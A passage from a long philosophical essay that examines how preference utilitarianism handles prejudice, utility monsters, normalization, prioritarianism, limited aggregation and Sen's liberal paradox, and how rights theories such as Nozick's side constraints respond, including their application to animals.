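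Harsanyi later agreed that the two elements may be inseparable. Riley (2008) reports in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi thought utilitarians could still refuse to count choices whose content shows undue bias for or against other people's interests. Hare was reluctant to exclude any external preferences. Harsanyi's solution may work for a philosopher who can stipulate what everyone wants, but a legislature has only votes, which, like the ballots on Proposition 12, record what people chose but not why.

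Dworkin concluded that people need rights because nobody can remove prejudice from a vote afterward. A constitution can instead forbid in advance the decisions that prejudice is likely to swing. One such right, which he called political independence, protects people from losing out because others think they deserve less or care less about them. Another, moral independence, protects people whose way of life others condemn. Dworkin described rights as trumps over the general welfare, but these two also correct how it is calculated, because they block results that would not have won if preferences about other people had been left out.

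Hart found this an odd basis for rights. If they exist only to counteract prejudice, people in a tolerant society will have fewer rights than people in a bigoted one. Dworkin accepted that the rights he had defended depend on the political theory they correct, and did not claim they were the only rights people have. Hart also thought a man forbidden to practise his religion has lost something more important than equal treatment. If a tyrant banned every religion, the wrong would be greater even though everyone would be treated alike.

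Hart's most damaging objection is that personal preferences can threaten freedom too. People may want to silence a speaker because they fear for their own safety or prosperity, without despising him or his opinions. The 10 million citizens who want a minority's land for a reservoir are seeking cheaper water for themselves, so Dworkin's filter excludes none of their preferences.

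## The utility monster: one being whose preferences are the strongest

The 10 million citizens who want a reservoir get their way because there are so many of them, but a single being could also get its way if its preferences were strong enough. It doesn't have to hate anyone or care what other people get, so neither Harsanyi's filter nor Dworkin's would remove its preferences from the total.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick described "utility monsters" that would gain far more from whatever other people gave up than those people would lose. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) quotes the passage. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster, because each sacrifice raises total utility. In terms of preferences, the monster wants every loaf of bread far more than hungry people do.

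### Three people and one harvest

Suppose Max, Ana and Ben depend on the same harvest. They can share it, or Max can have nearly all of it while Ana and Ben live close to starvation. The numbers measure how fully each person's preferences are satisfied over a lifetime.

| Person | Feed Max | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 400 | 100 |
| Ana | 4 | 64 |
| Ben | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 408 | 228 |

A majority would vote to share, but a preference utilitarian has to feed Max, because he gains 300 and the others lose only 60 each.

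This result depends on the size of Max's scale compared with the others'. Max would make the same choices between gambles if all his numbers were a tenth as large. Feeding him would then give a total of 40 + 4 + 4 = 48, against 10 + 64 + 64 = 138 for sharing. Feeding Max gives the higher total only if his numbers in the table are less than two and a half times too large.

A man who would risk everything for a feast may want it more than anyone has ever wanted anything, or he may just care very little about everything else, and he would behave the same way in either case. Someone who thinks it is meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences can therefore deny that Max is a utility monster, but must also deny that a mosquito net matters more to a child than five dollars matters to a donor.

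### Giving everyone the same scale

One repair is to scale down Max's preferences. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare ways of doing this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly study how to weigh rival moral theories when one is unsure which is true, but the same mathematics applies to people. They note that someone might want to dampen a utility monster's preferences for reasons of fairness, even if those preferences really are stronger than everyone else's.

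The simplest method is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best option a 1. Sharing then beats feeding Max by 2 to 1. But with only two options, the zero-one rule is the same as majority rule, since each person gives one point to the option they prefer. It protects Ana and Ben by ignoring how strongly anyone feels, so it would also let 60 people who each gain 1 outvote 40 who each lose 3, which is the kind of result that adding up preferences was supposed to prevent.

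Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method that rescales preferences separately for each decision can rank options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, just as majority votes on hen housing can. They therefore suggest setting each person's scale using all the decisions that might arise. Suppose Ana's and Ben's satisfaction could range from 0 to 100 over all those decisions, and Max's from 100 to 400. Feeding Max would then give him his whole range, which counts as 1, and take 0.6 from each of Ana and Ben. Sharing still wins, by 1.2 to 1. However large the monster's original scale, it can never gain more than 1 from any decision.

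Scaling everyone's preferences to the same range ignores the fact that some people have more at stake than others. Tomasik imagines a creature whose life can go in only two ways, with it eating either 62 cookies or 63. Someone else will either have a fulfilling life or be tortured for days and then killed. If both preferences are scaled to the same range, the extra cookie matters as much as avoiding torture and death, and two such creatures could outweigh the victim. Tomasik would instead take the intensity of the preferences into account, even though equal scales are tidier.

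People could also exploit the rule by proposing extreme options. Suppose the three are setting their scales for this decision alone, and Max proposes a third option, which would leave him at 100 and torment Ana and Ben until they were at −236. Nobody wants this option, but it widens Ana's and Ben's ranges from 60 to 300, so their preferences for sharing over feeding Max each shrink from 1 to 0.2. Max's preference for being fed still counts as 1, so he wins by 1 to 0.4, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two options.

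Setting the scales over a lifetime makes this trick harder, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to include. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, every rescaling method that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one person a dictator has this weakness and gives people reasons to lie.

Equal ranges also have the drawback of favouring fanatics. Suppose a fanatic rates half of all options 0 and half 1, while an ordinary person rates one option in a hundred 0, one in a hundred 1, and the rest 0.5. The fanatic has his whole range at stake in about half of all choices between two options, but the ordinary person hardly ever does.

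To correct this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend rescaling everyone's ratings to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the person's mean rating. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.5 for the fanatic and about 0.07 for the ordinary person, so rescaling makes the ordinary person's scale about seven times as long relative to the fanatic's.

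They defend this method with a principle of "equal say". Someone who rates every option the same has no influence on the total, and people gain influence as their ratings move away from this indifference. If we use ordinary geometric distance, people whose ratings have the same variance are equally far from indifference. Other measures of distance support other rules, such as giving everyone's ratings the same range, but they also reach equal variance through a second argument based on voting power.

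Equal variance limits a person's influence across many decisions taken together, but not on any particular one. Suppose 99 of every 100 options would leave Max at 100, and the other would raise him to 400. His standard deviation is about 30, so being fed is worth 10 standard deviations to him. If Ana and Ben each have a standard deviation of 20 and lose 3 standard deviations when Max is fed, feeding him wins by 10 to 6. But if half of all options would raise Max to 400, his standard deviation is 150, and sharing wins by 6 to 2. So the method restrains a monster like Nozick's, which constantly demands more, but it may not restrain one that has a single overwhelming wish.

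Rescaling is a reasonable way for people to reach an agreement when they can't tell whose preferences are stronger. It is harder to justify when they can tell, because it then treats a large loss as if it were a small one. Ana and Ben have a good objection to feeding Max, surely because they would starve, but these methods don't directly account for that.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians do take account of it, by giving a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the formula

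value = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where each w is one person's level of well-being and g is a concave function, which rises more and more slowly as w increases. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences and g is the square root, feeding Max has a value of 20 + 2 + 2 = 24. Sharing has a value of 10 + 8 + 8 = 26, so it wins.

Max would still get the food if he gained enough from it. Feeding him would be as good as the alternative if it raised him to 484, and better if it raised him higher. An ordinary sum would give him the food at any level above 220, so the square root roughly doubles the level he has to reach.

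Large numbers of people can overcome the extra weight in the same way. Suppose lowering Ana from 64 to 4 would raise each of many people from 100 to about 102. An ordinary sum favours this if at least 30 people gain, and the square-root formula favours it if more than 60 do. Discounting hatred has the same weakness, since a large enough majority can always outweigh the discount.

Prioritarians also have to decide how much priority to give the worse off. Derek Parfit illustrated the view with Nagel's example of a choice between moving to a city, where a sick child could get treatment, and moving to a suburb, where a healthy child would do better. He put the healthy child at 20 and the sick one at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. Prioritarians are supposed to be able to choose the city, but the square-root formula still favours the suburb, by 8 to about 7.6. Even a function that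 gives more priority to the worse off, such as −1/w, favours the city only slightly. The idea that the worse off matter more doesn't determine which function to use.

A rule called leximin gives absolute priority to the worse off. It ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is in each, and compares the next worst off only if there is a tie. Leximin therefore favors sharing however much Max would gain, because sharing leaves nobody below 64. But suppose Darsh and a thousand other people have the same serious illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that leximin ranks stopping Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse above curing all the others, which is hard to accept.

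In *The Monstrous Conclusion* (2024), Stroppa defends an intermediate view. The title's conclusion is that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one that consists of a single monster. Stroppa avoids this conclusion by choosing a function that approaches an upper limit without reaching it.

One such function is g(w) = w / (w + 36), which stays below 1. Sharing has a value of about 2.0, while feeding Max has a value of at most 1.2, even if he gains a billion units. The function −1/w also has an upper limit, and it favours sharing however much Max would gain. With both functions, benefits to different people still add up.

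Stroppa acknowledges that the view has the drawback of implying a kind of absolute priority. If Max were at 10,000, for example, he would be so close to the limit that no further gain to him, however large, could justify lowering Ana from 64 to 63.

Priority helps Ana and Ben only because Max is better off than they are when they share, and he doesn't have to be. If we subtract 500 from both of his numbers, he is at −100 when the others feed him and −400 when they don't. He still gains 300 from the food, so an ordinary sum gives the same answer as before. His life is now terrible either way, so a prioritarian has an extra reason to feed him.

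Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* defends utilitarianism using a monster that lives for an enormously long time, can't die and is always in agony. A resource that would relieve a human's mild suffering for a week would relieve the monster's agony for a year. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the monster should get all the resources that nobody yet owns. If so, it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's, and Nozick's example may seem so damning only because his monster is already doing well.

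That is a good reply to people who object to Nozick's monster because it is only one individual. It helps prioritarians less, because they have to give a suffering monster even more weight than utilitarians do. Chappell mentions Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", a being so badly off that giving it the slightest relief would justify great harm to everyone else.

### Refusing to add up small claims

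We can also stop many small gains from outweighing a few large losses by refusing to add the small gains up. Tomlin, in *On Limited Aggregation*, considers two choices. In the first, we can save either one person from death or many people from paralysis. In the second, we can save either one person from death or many people from mild headaches. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh a death, but that no number of mild headaches would.

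A utilitarian who adds up all claims must accept that enough headaches outweigh the one person's claim, which Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, treats as a well-known problem. Someone who refuses to add up claims must save the one person rather than prevent a million cases of paralysis. Supporters of limited aggregation add up smaller claims only when these are serious enough compared with the claim on the other side. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, found in three experiments with 383 participants that the intuitions behind this view are widespread. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, starts from the same mixed reactions to decisions about scarce resources.

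Limited aggregation handles the reservoir case well. If each citizen's gain of 1 unit is too small to count against a loss of 1,000, no number of thirsty citizens can justify expelling the minority. The rule could also stop the tiny claims of trillions of insects from outweighing a person's need for food.

With Max, however, limited aggregation can protect the others less than an ordinary sum would. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. Max stands to gain 300, so claims below 75, including Ana's and Ben's, don't count. In an ordinary sum, six people who each lost 60 would outweigh Max, but under limited aggregation even a million such people would not.

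A supporter could reply that starvation is more serious than missing a feast, whatever the numbers are. Ana's and Ben's claims would then come first, and sharing would be right even if there were a thousand monsters. Most people probably think this. But a claim can then be serious for reasons other than how strongly someone wants something, such as needing food to live. A preference utilitarian who accepts this has given up the view that only the satisfaction of preferences matters.

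### Inconsistent rescues

Even without a utility monster, limited aggregation can produce strange combinations of decisions. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. Rescuers must choose between saving one person from a loss of 100 and saving another from a loss of 60, and they save the person facing the larger loss. They must also choose between saving 1,000 people from losses of 10 each and saving one person from a loss of 50. Since 10 is a fifth of 50, the smaller claims count, and the rescuers save the 1,000.

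Now suppose the rescuers have to make both choices at once, and can save either everyone they chose before or the two people they turned down. The stronger of those two people's claims is 60. Each of the 1,000 small claims is 10, which is less than a fifth of 60, so they all drop out. That leaves 100 against 60 + 50 = 110, and the rescuers have to abandon everyone they chose before.

Joe Horton argued that views of this kind face a "fatal dilemma". Some allow this sort of reversal, in which two winning groups lose when combined. Others allow a losing group to overtake a winning one even though the winning group gains more and stronger new claims. For example, under the one-fifth rule, 1,000 people with claims of 10 beat 100 people with claims of 50. If two people with claims of 61 join the 1,000 and one person with a claim of 60 joins the 100, the claims of 10 drop out, and the smaller group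 wins by 5,060 to 122.

Hart replies in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that the first kind of reversal is unavoidable but not devastating. Hart thinks the second kind would be devastating, but that a better rule can avoid it. A supporter might say that the value of a small claim depends on what it competes with, so combining two choices creates a new choice. This is coherent, but it makes the right rescue depend on whether the rescuers happen to face two emergencies together.

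A series of decisions can raise a similar problem. Suppose a million people have headaches, and a pill that cures them has a one in a million chance of killing whoever takes it. Many people would take the pill, and it seems reasonable to let them. If all million take it, about one of them will die so that the rest can be rid of their headaches. Yet limited aggregation forbids letting one person die to cure headaches, however many there are.

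Horton argued against limited aggregation using cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that similar problems arise without risk. Wu thinks the fault lies with principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and rejects those instead of limited aggregation. But this means accepting that a series of individually correct choices can lead to a result that it would be wrong to choose directly.

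### A monster with blurry eyes

Limited aggregation also has a utility monster. *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a puzzle that arises because many opponents of adding up claims across people accept adding them up within a single life. A person may reasonably put up with pain now for a benefit later, since the same person experiences both.

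Suppose a doctor has one dose of a serum and two patients. One is a being that lives for an extremely long time and has slightly blurred vision for a few minutes every morning, which the serum would cure for life. The other faces three days of torture-like pain, which the serum would prevent. If one blurry morning is a millionth as bad as a day of this pain, and the being will live for another 8,200 years, it will have about three million blurry mornings, and its claim to the serum is as strong as the other patient's.

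If the being will live for 820,000 years, its claim is 100 times as strong as each patient's. An ordinary utilitarian would still give the serum to the patients if it could save more than 100 of them. But if limited aggregation excludes claims less than a hundredth as strong as the strongest one, it excludes the patients' claims when the being will live slightly longer than that. The doctor then has to cure the being's blurry eyes even if the serum could save infinitely many people from the pain.

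The natural solution is to compare how bad things are at each moment rather than over a whole life. A few minutes of blurred vision would then never outweigh a day of agony. But anyone who does this can no longer say that adding up is objectionable only when it combines different people's lives. They would also have to explain why a mild pain lasting decades can be worse for someone than a terrible afternoon, as it often seems to be.

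### Is such a being possible?

Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine Nozick's monster. With billions of people near starvation, a small part of the monster's food would do them enormous good. The monster could gain more by eating that food only if its life were millions of times better than that of the luckiest person we know.

Chappell adds that a longer life would not make up for this. Few people would give up a guaranteed 50 more good years for a gamble with equal chances of 100 more good years and immediate death, which suggests that the second 50 years would be worth less to them than the first. One explanation is that people can complete the projects they care about most in a normal lifetime. Chappell suggests that when we try to picture Nozick's monster, we picture a creature only somewhat happier than we are, and we rightly refuse to feed everyone to it, as a utilitarian also would.

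This reply is fairly convincing about happiness, but it works less well for preferences, because a being can want something intensely without having a wonderful life. Tomasik considers a person who says he would not accept one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. If we took him at his word, his preference would be infinitely strong and would outweigh everyone else's. Tomasik would treat it as extremely strong but finite. That seems sensible, but it means someone else has to decide how strong the person's preference is.

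Beings very different from humans might have even stronger preferences. niplav (2023) asks what would happen if preference utilitarians counted the preferences of possible beings and tried to create the ones that most wanted to exist. The being that most wanted to exist might resemble a bacterium-sized web of diamond more than a person. It also might not enjoy its existence much, since a being can want to exist without being happy. Nobody has shown that such a being is possible, but our failure to imagine its life is only weak evidence that it isn't.

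A utilitarian could reply that we would have no good reason to create a monster, and that we can decide what to do about one if it ever exists. This is fair as practical advice, but the utilitarian also has to explain why Ana and Ben may keep their share of the harvest. If we simply add up preferences by strength, they may keep it only because nobody like Max happens to live nearby.

Chappell is most confident about giving the monster resources that nobody owns yet, but concedes that it is much less obvious that people should give up what they already have, or their lives, to relieve even a monster in agony. The table is the same whether the harvest grew wild or Ana and Ben planted it. Adding the preferences differently can't take that difference into account, because the numbers contain no information about who is entitled to what.

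## Lady Chatterley's Lover: individual rights against unanimous preference

Ana and Ben could tell Max that their bread is not his to take. A rights constraint would support them, since it forbids taking the bread even if Max would gain far more than they would lose. Such a constraint can block what a majority prefers. More surprisingly, individual rights can also conflict with what everyone prefers.

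*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, even if most people want yours to be white. A natural remedy is to give each person the final say over a few matters of their own. Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always do this and also respect unanimous preferences.

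### One copy of the novel

Sen's example involves a prude, a libertine and a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which British prosecutors had tried to suppress as obscene ten years earlier. Either the prude reads the book, the libertine reads it, or nobody does.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it |
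| Libertine | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would dislike reading the book, but less than he would dislike the thought of the libertine enjoying it. The libertine would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort more.

Now suppose each man decides whether he himself reads the book.

1. The prude would rather leave the book on the shelf than read it. So it is better that nobody reads it than that he does.
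2. The libertine would rather read the book than leave it on the shelf. So it is better that he reads it than that nobody does.
3. The libertine therefore reads the book. But both men would prefer the prude to read it.

Both men would rather the prude read the book than the libertine, so by the Pareto principle that outcome is better. This makes the ranking circular, because the first two steps rank the libertine reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above the prude reading it. Whichever outcome is chosen, either one man is denied the choice over his own reading or both men prefer another outcome.

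Measuring the preferences more carefully doesn't help a preference utilitarian. If both men prefer one outcome to another, that outcome has the larger total, however strong their preferences are. Giving priority to the worse off or putting both men on the same scale doesn't change this. Dworkin's filter, which ignores what each man wants the other to do, gives the book to the libertine. But as Chang points out, the filter violates the Pareto principle.

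### The general result

The theorem doesn't depend on prudes or novels. Sen required three things of a rule for ranking outcomes:

- It must work for every possible combination of individual preferences.
- At least two people must each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher.

No rule can meet all three conditions without ranking some outcomes in a circle. Suppose Ann has the final say between outcomes A and B, and Ben has the final say between C and D. Ann's ranking, from best to worst, is D, A, B, C. Ben's is B, C, D, A. Ann prefers A to B, so A must be above B. Both prefer B to C, so B must be above C. Ben prefers C to D, so C must be above D. Both prefer D to A, so D must be above A, which completes the circle. Adding more people doesn't remove the circle if they all prefer B to C and D to A.

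Defining freedom differently doesn't necessarily avoid Sen's paradox. Philip Pettit and other republicans think freedom means having no master, even a kind one. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) argues that this kind of freedom has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's condition and leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Refusing to count some unanimous preferences

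Sen granted that a community can't lightly reject preferences that all its members share, but he thought his result pointed to "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule". He believed that whether to follow the principle should depend partly on the motives behind people's preferences. The two men agree that the prude should read the book, but only because each cares more about the other's reading than about his own.

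In 1976 Sen added that people may not want all their preferences to count. The economist Kotaro Suzumura sets out this idea in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), a collection of his papers. A liberal, in this sense, asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with everyone's preferences about their own affairs. The libertine could still hope that the prude reads the book without asking for that hope to count. His wish to read it himself would still count, so he would keep his own freedom. The Pareto principle would then have no unanimous preference to enforce. One such liberal is enough to remove the conflict, as long as the rights don't contradict one another.

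This is an attractive way to behave, but the theorem also covers societies with no liberals. If both men insist that all their preferences count, Sen has to say that it is better for the libertine to read the book, although neither of them agrees. Someone who thinks outcomes are good only because people prefer them can't make that judgment.

Saari and Petron (2019) suggest limiting the rights instead. One of their solutions gives a person the final say only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities", or serious harm, on others. In the example of the novel, each man's choice about his own reading moves the other from his first choice to his last. Such a limit is reasonable for noise or pollution. But if distress at what other people read also counts as serious harm, a person has a right to read a book only if doing so does not seriously distress anyone else. This rule would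 protect Williams's minority poorly, since its mere presence distresses its neighbours.

### Trading rights away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that the two men make a deal. The prude promises to read the book, and the libertine promises to leave it alone. Both get an outcome they prefer, and each has used his right by bargaining with it. Chang defends this solution and quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who thought that liberalism protects people's private affairs from unwanted interference, not from their own decision to trade.

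Sen complained that when rights conflict with the Pareto principle, Gibbard always sacrifices the rights. Chang answers that each man is only giving up something he wants less for something he wants more. Sen also noted that the libertine would find it hard to make sure the prude was really reading. That difficulty might prevent the deal, but it doesn't show that an enforceable deal would be bad.

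Sen's better reply is that one of the men may refuse to trade because he believes people should mind their own business. Chang says that they then no longer both prefer the deal, so the Pareto principle does not apply. Sen rightly insists that both might still be happier if they traded, but a person may knowingly give up some happiness for a principle, and a preference-based theory should allow for that choice. Sen later agreed that people should generally be free to trade rights of this kind.

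Suzumura objects to a more ambitious proposal, in which the men exchange the final say over their own reading. The libertine would then decide, based on his own preferences, whether the prude reads the book. Suzumura calls this paternalism rather than liberalism. He also gives an example in which such exchanges make previously consistent rights contradictory.

His objection is weak against a promise to read one book, because the prude knows what he is agreeing to and remains free to make his other choices. The objection is stronger when someone gives up the power to refuse anything in the future, as a person who sells herself into slavery does.

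### Rights that come before the ranking

Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what a right is. Sen treated a right as giving a person some control over how society ranks outcomes, whereas Nozick held that people exercise their rights first, and their choices fix some features of the world. If someone has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, nobody needs to rank outcomes in which that person lives in New York. Society may then rank the remaining outcomes, "if there are any choices left to make". Sugden (2008), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, agrees that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty.

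Nozick's approach avoids another paradox, which Gibbard discovered. Suppose two neighbours can each paint their front door pink or white. Ann wants the doors to match, and Ben wants them to differ. If each has the final say between any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of their own door, no outcome is acceptable, because Ben would choose to repaint his door whenever the doors match and Ann would choose to repaint hers whenever they differ. The two rights conflict even without the Pareto principle. On Nozick's view there is no contradiction, because Ann has a right to choose the colour of her door but no right to a match.

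Suzumura uses a different example to show that Nozick's picture is closer to the ordinary idea of freedom. Each man has his own copy of the novel and must choose whether to read it without knowing what the other will do. The prude most prefers that neither man reads it, then that both do, then that only the libertine does, and least of all that only the prude does. He avoids his worst outcome by not reading, and the libertine reads. The prude would now rather have read it too. In Sen's terms, he has not had his way in a matter that was his to decide, even though nobody stopped him from reading.

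However, Nozick's view doesn't make the conflict with unanimous preference disappear. Suppose again that each man has a copy, but with these preferences:

| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Neither reads | Only the prude reads | Only the libertine reads | Both read |
| Libertine | Both read | Only the prude reads | Only the libertine reads | Neither reads |

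The prude prefers not to read the book and the libertine prefers to read it, whatever the other does. If they choose freely, only the libertine reads it, though both would rather that only the prude did. Mezzetti accepts that Nozick's scheme can produce such results. Suzumura concludes that Sen's problem "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

Nozick can accept this, because he never thought that the purpose of rights was to satisfy preferences. Essential Scholars (2022) explains that he saw people as separate individuals who give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan. He concluded that others may not use them as means to their own ends. He may have drawn too much from this idea. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes him for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". We have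 a reason not to sacrifice a person lightly if people matter separately, but it doesn't follow that nobody may ever do so.

### Does every principle of fairness risk harming everyone?

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell reached the opposite conclusion from Sen. They argued that following any principle that gives weight to something besides people's welfare will sometimes mean choosing a policy that makes everyone worse off, and that this is a reason to reject all such principles.

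Suppose two policies satisfy everyone equally well, but a principle of fairness ranks the first above the second. Now suppose the second policy also gives everyone a penny. If such a small change can't reverse the ranking, the principle still ranks the first policy higher, even though everyone now prefers the second.

Chang replies that a theory of fairness can put the Pareto principle first and use its other principles only when people's preferences conflict. Suppose villagers dislike a neighbour's religious procession and offer him money to cancel it. If he would rather have the money, everyone prefers the deal, and Chang would allow it whatever the villagers' motives. If he would rather hold the procession, Chang would give no weight to their dislike of his religion.

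Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a couple of pennies could change the basis of the decision. The villagers' dislike counts if the payment leaves the neighbour a penny better off, but not if it leaves him a penny worse off. Chang thinks this difference matters despite the small sums, because only in the second case does someone have to lose so that others can get what they want. He is right, and most people accept similar differences elsewhere. A buyer who takes a bicycle against the owner's will does wrong, even if he leaves almost exactly the price the owner would have accepted.

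Chang's reply also shows why Sen's theorem is less of a threat to oppressed people than it may seem. The Pareto principle applies only when everyone agrees, so it no longer applies if even one person objects. The enslaved people of South Carolina objected, as would Williams's minority and the families living on the reservoir site. The threat to them comes from adding up gains and losses, not from unanimity. A theory can forbid oppressing people against their will without ever rejecting something that everyone wants.

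### A right not to be owned

Gibbard (1984), in *Utilitarianism and human rights*, lists freedom from enslavement first among the protections that human rights advocates want for everyone. If every person has a right not to be owned, nobody has to work out whether the masters' gains exceeded the slaves' losses. A national vote of 87 to 13 for slavery in 1860 could not have justified it, and neither could any number of people abroad who wanted cheap cotton. In Juba, the right would mean that the government could not force workers to stay on the plantations, though it could still offer them wages to stay.

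The right not to be owned would not give a freed person food or land, so it is not violated when a Camaican starves in a free country. People who think she has been wronged need to appeal to a further right, such as a right to help, and helping her requires other people to give something up.

If rights are tradable, she can give hers up by selling herself to a master in Juba. Nozick accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. One can reply that the right is inalienable because its purpose is to protect a person's power to refuse, which she would lose for good. But if she and the buyer both want the sale and nobody else objects, forbidding it violates the Pareto principle, so Sen's dilemma applies to slavery after all. Opponents of slavery contracts have to override a unanimous preference, or argue that hunger or ignorance makes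 the seller's preference a poor guide to what she wants.

Rights can also conflict with one another. In 1863 the Union began conscripting men for the war that ended American slavery. Conscription forces people to work and risk their lives, so a strict right against forced labour would seem to forbid it, even when it frees millions of others. A theory that treats rights as goals would allow it, because it reduces the total amount of forced labour. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates the difference with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that will kill ten. He should do so if respect for rights is a goal, but not if it is a side constraint.

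Many people would forbid the execution but allow the conscription. They could say conscripts share a burden the law can distribute fairly, and that the war was necessary to protect the same right for others. That is plausible, but then the right against forced labour has exceptions, and someone has to weigh competing considerations to find them.

### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

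If hens and pigs had a right not to be owned, farming them would have to end, even on farms that treat them well. A narrower right against close confinement would end cages and sow stalls but permit free-range farms. Under either right, ten million people's enjoyment of cheap eggs could not justify keeping a hen in a cage.

It is unclear whether animals can have such rights on Nozick's theory. They have separate lives, as people do, but if rights depend on the ability to plan a whole life, then hens, babies and people with severe lifelong cognitive disabilities don't have them. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on Nonhuman Animals*, discusses Nozick's later suggestion that belonging to the human species may matter in itself. That would protect all humans, but it needs a defence, because slaveholders also thought that belonging to their group mattered in itself. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory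 of Justice* describes a broader view on which having interests is enough for having rights, so both children and animals can have them.

In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick considers a compromise he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under it, people may not sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others, but they may sacrifice an animal if the benefits are greater than the harm.

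Even this would require large changes to how people treat animals. Nozick imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in the way and the swing will smash its skull. The person takes no pleasure in smashing the skull and could exercise some other way, but it wouldn't be as much fun. Nozick asks what principle would forbid the swing but allow killing animals for the extra pleasure of eating them. He thought the extra benefits Americans got from eating animals did not justify eating them.

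Nozick also rejected the argument that farm animals benefit from being bred for food because they would not otherwise exist. Suppose a couple who already have the legal limit of children propose to have another and kill it at the age of three. The child would get three years of life it would not otherwise have had, but once it exists, it has claims even against the people who created it. He thought animals might have such claims too, though perhaps weaker ones.

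However, he doubted that the compromise protects animals enough. If people always gained more from using animals than the animals lost, people would be utility monsters to the animals, and the compromise would let people sacrifice nearly all of them. The televised bullfight would pass the test if enough people watched it.

The compromise may also protect people too much. It forbids causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from terrible suffering, if that person is not responsible for the suffering. Nozick wondered whether it would even rule out penalties for cruelty to animals. If so, laws like Proposition 12 would be hard to enforce. He concluded that "even for animals, utilitarianism won't do as the whole story", but he did not say what should replace it.

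Full rights for every animal would be very demanding. Farmers kill insects to protect crops, and an absolute right to life for insects would leave many people without food. A defender of animal rights could give stronger rights to animals with richer mental lives, or allow exceptions when respecting a right would be disastrous. Both replies are reasonable, but they bring back questions about how much each animal counts.

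### One life against a million

Utilitarians point out that rights theories about people face hard cases, too. *The Rights Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) discusses a doctor who could kill a healthy patient, Chuck, and use his organs to save five others. Utilitarianism seems to imply that she should kill him, but almost everyone thinks she shouldn't.

Their first reply is that killing Chuck probably would not have the best results. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the public will find out and 100 people will then die because they are afraid to go to hospital. The expected loss is ten lives, which is more than the net gain of four from the transplants. The doctor should also consider that most people who think a murder will do good are wrong. A utilitarian therefore has strong reasons to give patients a firm right not to be killed, and to train doctors never to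 consider killing them.

Suppose scientists could use Chuck's body to grow organs for a million people. An absolutist still forbids killing him, while a moderate allows it once enough lives are at stake and has to say how many are enough. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell find any such number arbitrary. They also think the absolutist will have trouble with risk, such as a procedure that is certain to save millions of people but has a tiny chance of killing Chuck.

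Nozick mostly set aside the question of whether rights give way to prevent a catastrophe. Moderates have the more believable view, and the charge of arbitrariness doesn't refute it. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. Similarly, five lives may be too few to justify killing Chuck and a billion may be enough, even if no precise number marks the change. But moderates have to admit that a large enough number can outweigh a right, just as it can outweigh a discount on hateful preferences.

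The three also argue that if the six patients did not know which of them was healthy, they would all agree to the transplants, because each would have a five in six chance of surviving instead of one in six. This is Harsanyi's equal-chance test again, and it would also favour expelling a small enough minority to build the reservoir. People who think the minority has a right to its land will not accept the test as a way to decide Chuck's rights.

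The utilitarian case for rights is much stronger in practice. Hare's argument for condemning slavery without exceptions also supports a strict ban on cages, since egg producers and shoppers have reasons to underestimate how much cages harm hens. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that rights can restrain officials who might misuse their discretion. But Chang objects that their measure of total welfare includes racist preferences, so even an official who maximized it honestly could be dangerous.

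### Are rights just very important preferences?

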